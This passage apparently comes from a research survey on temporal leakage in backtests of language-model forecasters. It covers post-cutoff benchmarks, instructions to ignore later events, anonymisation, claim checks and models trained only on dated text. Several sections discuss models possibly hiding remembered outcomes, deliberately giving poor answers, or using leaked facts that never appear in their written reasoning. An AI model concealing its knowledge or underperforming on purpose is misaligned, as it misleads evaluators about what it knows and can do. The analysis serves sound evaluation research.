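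Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, argue that a newly published question may test old material, because sites republish old problems and a new exam may cover facts that have been in textbooks for decades. They therefore build questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. They find these facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that stores facts with start and end dates. For example, Wikidata records that the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. For a model with a cutoff before the move, a program writes the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" It then finds a version of a Wikipedia article from after the move that gives the answer, and the model receives this article with the question.

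The process needs no human labour, so testers can rebuild the benchmark for each new model. Human reviewers judged the answers correct for 96.7% of simple questions and 97.3% of questions that combine several facts.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts from before and after the models' cutoffs. Scores generally fell after the cutoff, which they interpret as a sign of contamination in the earlier questions. Outdated knowledge is another plausible explanation. The article usually agrees with what the model already knows on earlier questions but contradicts it on later ones, where a model that relies on memory instead of the article will give the outdated answer. Scores could therefore fall even if memory gave no help on the earlier questions. The multiple-choice version includes the outdated answer as an option, which helps to distinguish this error from others.

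Much of the score also reflects how well a model finds information in a long text. Vicuna 7B, an older open model, gave the exact answer to 66.8% of simple questions when given only the right article, but 15.3% when also given seven irrelevant ones.

Wu and colleagues call the benchmark "strictly contamination-free", but this is true only if the model's stated cutoff is correct. A fact can also become public before its start date, as when a club announces a transfer weeks before the player joins. The gap of a few months that Paleka and colleagues recommend would deal with most such cases.

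Someone also has to keep writing or collecting new questions. Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that two earlier benchmarks of this type, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had hardly been updated recently.

### New claims that old facts can settle

In fact-checking benchmarks, a system searches for evidence and decides whether a public claim is true. *DEFAME* (2024), which describes one such system, notes that the claims in three popular benchmarks all date from before GPT-4o's cutoff. Journalists had published verdicts on these claims online, so GPT-4o's training data probably included many of them. *VeriTaS* (2026) introduces a benchmark with quarterly updates and reports that models made more errors on claims from after their cutoffs.

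He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, argue that using newer claims is not enough to avoid contamination. They compared 491 claims from AVeriTeC, none later than October 2020, with 901 claims from the last three months of 2025, which they call ClaimReview2025Q4. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim without searching. Another model then extracted the evidence from this article and from the one by professional fact-checkers. The researchers compared the two sets of evidence using three measures of similarity, and if all three exceeded a threshold, they counted the claim as potentially contaminated for the model that wrote the article.

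They flagged between 17.1% and 29.3% of the 2025 claims, depending on the model. The highest figure is for a version of Qwen3.5 with no exact cutoff, so its training data may well include the last months of 2025. Among the four models with stated cutoffs, the range was 17.1% to 23.0%.

The examples that He and colleagues publish don't involve knowledge of later events. One claim from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the press covered it widely. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could work out from his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 that he would be too young.

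This is contamination only in a loose sense. A forecaster who used the same two facts to predict that Barron Trump would not be a senator in 2029 would be reasoning well, and nobody would call that leakage. He et al. use the term because they want to test whether a system can find evidence, and a model that already has the evidence doesn't need to search for it. Their objection is therefore a good one for tests of search, but it doesn't show that questions from after the cutoff leak their outcomes.

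They then ran each model in DEFAME's fact-checking system, with access to web search, and compared its scores on flagged and unflagged claims. The scores are Macro-F1, which gives each type of verdict equal weight however often it occurs:

| Model | Flagged claims | Other claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.2 | 49.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.5 | 47.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4 | 46.8 | 9.6 |
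| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1 | 52.5 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 2.2 |

The differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Gemini 3.0 Flash was best on the flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 was best on the others.

He and colleagues attribute the differences to contamination, but flagged claims may be easier to begin with. Many websites usually report the facts a model has learned well, so those facts are also easier to find by searching. The two groups came from the same three months, which rules out a change in the news. They were also similar in topic and style, but they could still differ in difficulty. A better test would give the same claims to a model that has similar ability but has not learned the relevant facts.

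For their final comparison, they kept only the 154 of 901 claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any of the six models. No model scored above 56 on these claims. The smaller set is a stricter test of searching, but it is less representative of a fact-checker's work, because many false claims that people spread can be refuted with facts that have been public for years.

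## Can a model be made to ignore what it knows?

Testers usually can't remove knowledge of an outcome from a commercial model, and training a new model on dated text is expensive. They have therefore tried telling existing models to ignore events after the forecast date, hiding names and dates in the text the models read, and checking the models' written reasoning for later information. These methods often reduce the leakage that a tester can see, but it is much harder to show that they remove the effect of leakage on the forecast.

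### Telling a model that it is 2010

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, began by measuring how much economic data GPT-4o had memorized, using queries that gave little more than a date. Its answers for the US unemployment rate between 1990 and its October 2023 cutoff were wrong by 0.03 percentage points on average. For the daily closing value of the S&P 500 share index, the average error was 0.61%. For dates after the cutoff, the average errors rose to 0.26 points for unemployment and 16.9% for the index.

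They then asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told the model to use nothing from after December 2010. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 2.5%. The results depended on where they put the instruction:

| Place of the instruction | Accuracy up to 2010 | Later quarters answered | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 50 of 51 | 98.0% |
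| User's message only | 98.8% | 18 of 50 | 66.7% |
| Both | 97.6% | 13 of 51 | 69.2% |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. GPT-4o was about 98% accurate both before and after 2010, compared with 40% after its real cutoff. The 40% figure comes from only five quarters, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, but nobody can forecast growth with 98% accuracy. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model mostly declined to answer. Declining is better than leaking, but it leaves a tester with very few forecasts to score.

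In another test, they asked for each day's S&P 500 close and told the model to use nothing from after the previous day. The average error was only 0.81%, but the model could have done that well without leakage by repeating the previous close, because the index usually moves by less than 1% in a day. However, it also got the direction of the change right 70% of the time, compared with 42% for dates after its real training cutoff, which is hard to explain without memory.

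### Why a lower score proves little

Suppose a tester asks a model to forecast, as of September 2008, US growth in the last quarter of that year. If the model predicts a deep contraction, it may have reasoned well or remembered the financial crisis. If it predicts mild growth, it may have reasoned its way to a wrong forecast, or it may have remembered what economists were predicting that September and imitated them.

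A tester who tells a model to ignore everything after September 2008 wants to know what the same model would have predicted if its training had stopped then. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the model's answer cannot reveal this. The model may have recalled the outcome to produce a good forecast, or imitated a worse forecaster to produce a bad one. The researchers extend the proof to models fine-tuned to "forget" later events, because these models may only have learned to hide what they know.

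The proof means a tester can't confirm from the answers alone that an instruction worked, though the before-and-after check can still provide evidence that it failed.

### Simulated and true ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* applies this check to nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest model cutoff (April 2024) and 276 after the latest (January 2025). The researchers asked each question with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without a request to reason step by step. They call it "simulated ignorance" when a model obeys the instruction and "true ignorance" when a model has not seen the outcome.

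Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The paper labels these as scores with the instruction, but that would contradict its other results. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models had read more about elections and wars.

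The later questions were not much harder for people. Metaculus forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. But part of the remaining gap could come from the later questions' longer time horizon. As of January 2023, the earlier questions were at most 15 months from resolving and the later ones at least two years. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the more distant events.

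A comparison of two models avoids this problem. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored better (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), which has an earlier cutoff. On questions that neither could have seen resolved, DeepSeek was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21). DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 could have come from remembered outcomes or from more recent background knowledge. The instruction prohibited using either, so it failed in both cases.

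Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. With the instruction in place, it raised the gap from 0.064 to 0.067 for ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the three models trained to reason. An automated check found information from after January 2023 in fewer than 2% of the written reasons, so the researchers conclude that leaked information can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

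The gap in scores supports that conclusion better than the published examples do, because a reader could catch the leaked knowledge in two of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from November 2024.

### Events that the question doesn't mention

Instructions seem to work best for questions directly about something that happened after the as-of date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on direct facts, changed word meanings, and events that depended on another, later event. In one example of the third kind, the models were asked when, as of 2018, the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the Games.

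The models changed their answers as instructed for about 82.5% of the facts and 70% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the dependent events. The low rate for dependent events is a problem for backtests, because most forecasting questions depend on many events that aren't named in the question.

Reasoning models did much better on the dependent events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Reasoning models had the larger gap in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, but that paper measured something different. A model can work out that the Olympics normally take place every four years and choose 2020, yet its memory can still shift the probability it gives on another question.

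In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the instruction by having the model restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date. On the dependent events, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it instead to "think step by step" lowered the share to 25.1%, possibly because longer reasoning brought up more facts from after the cutoff.

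Even the better prompt failed on a third of the questions. Success rates also depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of Gao and colleagues' dependent events but on 57% of the subset of those events that Asai and colleagues used. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without the instruction, which may explain much of the difference.

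### Leakage in four kinds of task

*ExAnte* tests instructions on a wider range of tasks. In the table, the first figure is the leakage rate when the researchers gave the model only an as-of date, and the second is the rate when they also told it not to use later information:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices one year ahead | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
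| Dates of events one month ahead | 34.0% → 9.5% | 34.8% → 5.3% | 96.6% → 94.4% |
| Facts about Wikipedia topics | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Notable computer science papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

For share prices, the researchers first checked that the model could recall the real price, then counted a forecast as leaked if it was within 3% of that price. The instruction nearly eliminated leakage in GPT-4o by this measure. But the average difference between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, which is more than the price of almost all the shares.

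GPT-4o may have deliberately given poor answers, or it may have obeyed the instruction. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20-for-1 in mid-2022, so an honest forecaster in 2021 could have named a price thousands of dollars above the post-split price. The same figure fits both explanations, which is the difficulty Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe.

In the second task, the model had to give the date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster. The question's wording reveals that the event happened, so the only valid response is to decline. Leakage was much higher when the as-of date was only a week before the event, at 38% for GPT-4o even with the instruction. At least one published example, about when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground, is faulty because its as-of date is 28 January 2012 and the ship ran aground on 13 January.

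For the Wikipedia task, the model had to write facts about a topic using only information from before a given date, for example about Apple before the end of 2016. Instructions made almost no difference to leakage. Asking the model to check and correct its own answer didn't help either, though it reduced leakage in many of the other tests. The Wikipedia leakage rates may be somewhat too high, because comparing two versions of an article can't separate new facts from old ones that editors added late. A true statement about Apple's founding in 1976 could count as leakage if nobody had added it to the article by the end of 2016.

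### Removing names

Many financial studies ask a model to rate old news as good or bad for a company, then test whether the ratings predict the company's share price. Memory can affect these ratings too. A model that has read about the 2008 crisis may judge a 2007 article on housing more harshly than a reader would have at the time. A popular remedy is anonymisation, which removes the details that could connect a text to what the model remembers.

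Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company and product names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". They had GPT-3.5 rate the sentiment of both versions, then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. To their surprise, trades based on the anonymised headlines earned higher returns than trades based on the originals between 2015 and September 2021, when the model could have remembered what happened next.

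They explain this by separating lookahead from what they call distraction. For example, the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral. A model that has memorized the poor results may label it bad news, which is lookahead and makes money in a backtest. If the model has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019, it may label the headline good news, which is distraction and loses money. Since lookahead should only raise returns, they conclude that distraction must have lowered returns by more than lookahead raised them.

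The gain from lookahead could still have been large but hidden by a larger loss from distraction. After the model's cutoff, the difference between the two sets of headlines was no longer statistically significant, which suggests to Glasserman and Lin that most of the harm from distraction came from knowledge of later events. Temporal leakage can therefore make a backtest look worse as well as better.

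Removing names also doesn't reliably hide the company. One of their anonymised headlines still mentioned the game *Halo Infinite*, which identifies Microsoft. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements of earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It identified 66% of calls by large companies and 31% by small ones.

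Masking hides a company's identity better in short texts. GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time when given single masked headlines about the largest companies, hardly better than always guessing the company with the most headlines (7.0%).

Lopez-Lira and colleagues at first recommended going further and rewriting each headline as a general statement of its economic effect. For example, "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a sentence about a firm gaining revenue from new customers. They later judged this insufficient, partly because GPT-4o still identified Apple from 46% of the rewritten headlines about it. But GPT-4o may have guessed Apple often, since it identified Nvidia from only 0.6% of that company's rewritten headlines and correctly named Apple 39% of the time even for headlines from after the model's training cutoff.

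### What is lost with the names

Names and numbers also carry legitimate information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This suggests deeper trouble if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may suggest careful cost control if it is a profitable technology company. After anonymisation, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model can't tell them apart.

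To measure how much anonymising the text reduces accuracy when the model can't rely on memory, they used earnings calls from after GPT-4o mini's training cutoff. The model estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would lower each company's credit rating within a year. Its estimates from the original text were more accurate than those from anonymised text, which added no significant information to the original estimates. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping place names did.

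Wu and colleagues also had the model quote the passages behind its judgements. They attribute about 41% of the loss to the model finding different evidence and 59% to its judging the same passage differently. A tester who sees weaker results after anonymisation could therefore easily mistake lost information for removed leakage. The best check is to repeat the comparison on texts from after the model's cutoff, because the model cannot remember their outcomes.

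*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from another text instead of deleting them. This should keep the text more natural, but it could mislead the model. For example, if a technology company's layoff announcement carried a struggling retailer's name, the layoffs would look like bad news.

### Checking the reasons claim by claim

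*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes TimeSPEC, a forecasting system that tries to remove later information from a model's written reasons. It uses the paper's method of splitting the reasons into claims and estimating each claim's influence on the forecast. The system dates a claim by searching for the earliest date on which it was public. If a date is vague, it uses the latest possible day, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. It estimates influence by rerunning the forecast with different combinations of claims and calculating Shapley values from the results.

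The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from later claims:

Leakage rate = Σ |*φ*ᵢ| *ℓ*ᵢ / Σ |*φ*ᵢ|

Here *φ*ᵢ is the influence of claim *i*, and *ℓ*ᵢ is 1 if the claim became public only after the as-of date and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast for the Nobel question rests on three claims with influences of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If only the second became public after the as-of date, perhaps because it mentions travel plans for Oslo, the leakage rate is 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

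TimeSPEC first drafts a forecast using date-filtered search, then checks every claim. If any are too recent, it searches again, writes a new draft and checks that too. It makes the final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the approved claims.

The researchers tested it on 1,942 questions that had resolved before all three models' cutoffs. The table gives the leakage rate, then the Brier score:

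| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Compared with date-filtered search alone, TimeSPEC cut measured leakage by 83% to 89% and made the Brier scores worse by 0.003 to 0.015. The scores may have worsened partly because TimeSPEC correctly removed leakage and partly because it wrongly rejected useful evidence.

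TimeSPEC also reduced leakage on 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, where leaked facts could come only from the search. The leakage rate was 17% to 19% with date-filtered search and 3% to 4% with TimeSPEC, which makes TimeSPEC a promising filter for search results.

Checking claims is less convincing as a way to stop a model from using what it remembers. The researchers argue that unchecked knowledge can't affect the final forecast because only approved claims enter the prompt. But if the model that reads the prompt remembers that Nihon Hidankyo won, it can give a higher probability based on the same approved claims. It can also select its claims with the result in mind, which would contaminate the forecast even if every claim passed the check. For example, it could list the group's decades of campaigning and leave out its rivals' strengths.

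A tester could use the two copies of the model from Zhang and Stadie's planted-leakage experiment to check whether remembered outcomes still affect forecasts when the stated reasons contain no leaked information. One copy had read the outcomes, and the other had read the same documents without them. If the first copy still forecast better when both were run with TimeSPEC, its memory would be affecting the forecasts.

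## Can a model be trained only on text from before a date?

Several research groups have trained such models. This avoids the main problem of the previous section, which was getting a model to ignore outcomes that appear in its training text. But the developer needs a large amount of reliably dated text, and has to keep later knowledge out of both the main training and the fine-tuning.

### Building one model per year

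Researchers often train a series of models with successive cutoff dates, usually one for each year. A tester can then make each backtested forecast with the newest model whose training text ends before the outcome was known.

For Time Machine GPT, Drinkall and colleagues trained 12 models from scratch, one with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2011 to 2022. News articles made up 60% of the text, and the rest was Wikipedia, rebuilt from its revision history. They kept these shares the same every year so that the models would differ in knowledge but not in general ability. Each model has 117 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

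The models are too weak to be useful forecasters. They scored about 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, so they did no better than guessing. The paper describes them as comparable to other small models, but this relies partly on a pronoun test on which all 12 scored exactly 63.46%, probably because they gave the same answer to every question.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, used a method that needs less compute for ChronoGPT. They trained one model on 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, then continued its training on each year's new text and saved a copy at every year-end from 1999 to 2024. Later versions have therefore had more training as well as newer text, so they may do better for reasons unrelated to later knowledge.

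Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2024, using about 100 billion tokens of web text for each. They selected pages by the date Common Crawl copied them, so the pages may be old but can't contain anything written after the cutoff. Giving every model the same amount of text makes comparisons between years fairer but takes more computation. Each round of training took about 2,000 hours of processor time, so the series presumably took about 24,000.

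To check for leakage, He and colleagues asked ChronoBERT, a companion series of models that fill in missing words, for the winners of six US presidential elections. No version named a president who was first elected after its cutoff. This is weak evidence against leakage, because a model can fail to name a president even when its training text covers him. The 1999 version answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election, which was well within its training period.

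### Keeping later knowledge out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add knowledge from after the cutoff date, because people or other models usually wrote the example conversations recently. One example about smartphone apps could teach a model with a 1999 cutoff something that nobody knew in 1999.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* describes how ChronoGPT's developers tried to prevent this. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 check each example for anything that was created or first became important after 1999. They kept only the roughly 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 judged clean with a confidence of 10 out of 10. Every version of ChronoGPT, including the 2024 one, used this same set.

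The developers then had the models complete sentences about six major events, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Across all versions, the models completed 76 of 80 sentences correctly when the event came before their cutoff, and none of 76 when it came after. The paper also gives a formal argument that leakage is zero, but this depends on the text's dates and GPT-4.1's judgements all being correct, and the paper says either could be wrong.

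This kind of screening removes facts but not style. GPT-3 wrote about 67,000 of the examples, so the 1999 version may have learned to phrase its answers like a model from 2020.

Yan and colleagues used a stricter method. They had a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write questions and answers from each year's own web pages. The model could use only words from the page and a list of connecting words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program rejected anything else. This gave them about 60,000 examples for each year.

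### Do models with later knowledge earn more in backtests?

If later knowledge inflates a backtest, a model that has read about the test period should do better than one that hasn't. Yan and colleagues tested this by having models rate 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They then simulated one-day trades, buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news.

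The clean version of the test used the previous year's model to rate each headline, while the other version used the 2024 model for headlines from all 11 years. Yan and colleagues also tested ChronoGPT and PIT-4B, a larger series described in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

They compared the results using the Sharpe ratio, which measures how large a strategy's returns are relative to how much they vary. For a strategy like this one, the usual yearly version is:

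Sharpe ratio = (average daily return / standard deviation of daily returns) × √252

There are about 252 trading days in a year. If a strategy earns 0.1% a day on average with a standard deviation of 0.5%, its Sharpe ratio is about 3.2. The paper doesn't state the unit of its average returns, but the figures fit per cent a day:

| Model | Average return, clean | Average return, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
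|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 1.02 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, not fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| PIT-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.90 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, not fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The 2024 model earned more in every case. For the fine-tuned DatedGPT, the average return rose by 40% but the Sharpe ratio rose by only 14%, because the returns also varied more. A real trader could not expect to earn 0.73% a day, and the figures appear to leave out trading costs, so the difference between the models is more informative than the size of the returns.

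Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) for this model. They measured how well the difference between the 2024 model's rating and the clean model's rating predicted the next day's return, after accounting for the clean rating. The result was highly significant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead.

If two analysts rate the same headlines without knowing the future, and they make different mistakes, adding the second analyst's ratings would improve a forecast that used only the first's. Two clean models would probably show a "premium" for the same reason, but Yan and colleagues don't report testing two clean models.

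A direct comparison gives a much smaller figure. When the rating rose by one standard deviation, the next day's return was 28.3 basis points higher with the clean models and 33.0 higher with the 2024 model, a difference of 4.7.

### Could better training explain the difference?

The 2024 versions of PIT-4B and ChronoGPT were trained for longer than the earlier versions, so the extra training could easily explain some of their higher returns. DatedGPT gives a fairer comparison because all its models were trained on the same amount of text.

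The quality of that text may have differed, though. The fine-tuned models' HellaSwag scores rose almost every year, from 47.6% for the 2013 model to 53.2% for the 2024 one. Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, partly because PIT-4B's clean results were stable after 2014. Better language models also didn't always earn more, which counts against this explanation. Without fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 had a Sharpe ratio of 3.30, while the 3-billion-parameter version had a ratio of 2.77.

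Later knowledge therefore probably explains part of DatedGPT's gain, but the experiment can't show how much. Researchers could test this by having all 12 models rate headlines from 2025, which none of them could have read about. If the 2024 model still earned more than the older ones, better training or fresher background knowledge would explain at least some of its advantage.

Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, used a different task to separate the effect of later text from the effect of extra training. The models had to match an analyst's question to the executive's answer from the same call. Brini trained each model starting from the previous year's, as in ChronoGPT. For comparison, Brini gave copies of the models the same amount of extra training on text they had already read.

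A model that had read the test year's calls found the right answer 0.41 percentage points more often than the model available at the time. Extra training on old text lowered the score by 0.27 points, so the very small gain came from the later text.

The same models didn't forecast share returns any better when their training data included later text. Their forecasts of company earnings did improve, but the result was uncertain for earnings calls that none of the models had been trained on.

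Other studies have also found little inflation in share-price forecasts. In a study by He and colleagues, language models turned headlines into embeddings (lists of numbers), and a separate statistical model used these to predict returns. The Sharpe ratio was 4.80 with clean versions of ChronoBERT and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, which is over 50 times larger and was trained on text up to December 2023. The difference was not statistically significant.

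*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* also used embeddings and found no clear advantage from later knowledge. The clean fine-tuned PIT-4B earned 11.3% a year after accounting for the returns of the version trained on the whole period, while that version earned 4.5% after accounting for PIT-4B's returns. In Yan and colleagues' test, however, the later version of the same model did better.

Differences in how researchers use a model may explain this disagreement. Brini points out that a model asked for its opinion can repeat what its training text said about an outcome, while a forecast from embeddings can use only the information the embeddings capture. The embedding results therefore offer little reassurance to a tester who asks a model directly for forecasts.

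### TypewriterLM, a model from 1913

Web pages at least have a crawl date, but for older periods developers have to rely on scanned print and library catalogues. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text was supposed to date from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text's 54 billion tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries.

Many scans contained material added by modern libraries and editors. The developers removed ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", catalogue numbers, donors' names, web addresses, and lines crediting publishers and editors. They also built the model's vocabulary of word fragments from the old text, to avoid fragments chosen to suit modern words.

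For fine-tuning, TypewriterLM's developers used nearly the same rule as DatedGPT. An answer could contain only words from one old source passage and a short list of function words, and any number had to appear in the passage. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote questions to match the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. They then trained a copy of TypewriterLM on these examples to write questions, which produced a second set of 287,860 examples.

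The rule makes it hard to introduce a new name or invention. But modern models helped choose which examples to keep, and someone can express a modern opinion in old words.

To test the cutoff, the developers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and measured how well the model predicted each event's description and year. Its predictions were worse for events after 1913, as expected of a model trained only on earlier text.

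They then described events to the model and asked for the year and an explanation. For this test they kept 1,744 events, leaving out those whose descriptions contained a year and those that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite couldn't date correctly. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict mark required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed mark required only the detail. The table includes talkie, the dated model from 1930 that knew about Roosevelt's presidency:

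| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, not fine-tuned | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, small fine-tuning set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, large fine-tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie, fine-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

When fine-tuned on the large set, TypewriterLM recalled about one of the 1,168 later events under strict scoring and seven under relaxed scoring. Some of the seven may have been guesses, since the questions described the events.

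These low rates may partly reflect poor recall in general, since the model also failed to recall most events from before 1913. But under the relaxed scoring, it recalled those earlier events over 30 times as often as later ones, so its training text probably contained little about later history.

TypewriterLM's developers traced two leaks to their likely sources. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version generated a description of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The training text included later volumes of a report series on American mineral resources, which began in 1882, and of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library's main date for such a series can be the year of the first volume, so a filter that uses this date also accepts every later volume.

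### Checking the dates of old text

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes similar problems with 3.1 billion words of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. One check found 13 scans of modern editions, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. Kocur also searched for anachronisms such as "Gestapo", but simple searches caused many false alarms. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, and a 1908 loan agreement mentioned 1968 because the last payment was due then. In one encyclopedia, the scanning software had misread "1289" as "1989".

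Spelling was another clue, because Polish publishers standardised some word endings after 1918. But some earlier publications already used the new endings, so Kocur treated spelling only as supporting evidence.

Some later text remained even in the part of the collection that people had transcribed by hand. It included translations of Proust from the 1930s, which the library had filed under the period of the original work. Kocur estimates that later text from this source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole collection. If the share of words is similar, even the lower figure is over a million words, which can cover a good deal of later history.

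### What dated training costs

The earlier the cutoff, the less text there is to train on. PIT-4B was trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text, but that source begins in 2013, so the series can't be used to backtest forecasts of the 2008 financial crisis. For the 1999 cutoff, He and colleagues had only 7 billion tokens, and they made more than 70 passes over them to train ChronoBERT. Kocur's largest model has just 349 million parameters because there was too little Polish text to train a much larger one.

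Models trained on so little text are weak. TypewriterLM scored 36.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 65.9% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. The test's modern language explains part of the gap. When the developers rewrote some of the questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%.

More text and computing power help. PIT-4B took about 28,000 hours of processor time to train and is much better than ChronoGPT. In its developers' own results, it still scored well below Google's Gemma 3 model of about the same size, although they conclude that avoiding lookahead reduces performance "very little". PIT-4B averaged 58.1% across seven tests, and Gemma 3 averaged 69.2%. On easy school science questions, the scores were 54.4% and 81.8%.

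This weakness makes it difficult to use a dated model to measure how much a stronger model has memorised. In a test with share-price headlines from 2007 to 2023, the fine-tuned ChronoGPT, which had no knowledge of later events, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. Two ordinary models, Qwen-1.5-1.8B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored 1.53 and 1.76. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* concludes that at least 54% to 62% of the ordinary models' performance would remain without leakage.

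That is a reasonable minimum, because ChronoGPT is the weaker model. But the rest of the gap could come from memory, greater skill or both. Skill clearly matters, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored only 0.38 even though its training data could also have covered most of the test period.

To separate memory from skill, a tester would need two models of the same size, trained the same way on similar text, with different cutoffs. DatedGPT provides small models that meet these conditions. The developer of a leading commercial model would have to train a second model at close to full cost, and no developer seems to have published one. DatedGPT's results can't replace that comparison, because larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions and so may have more leakage.

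## Do live questions and frozen archives solve the problem?

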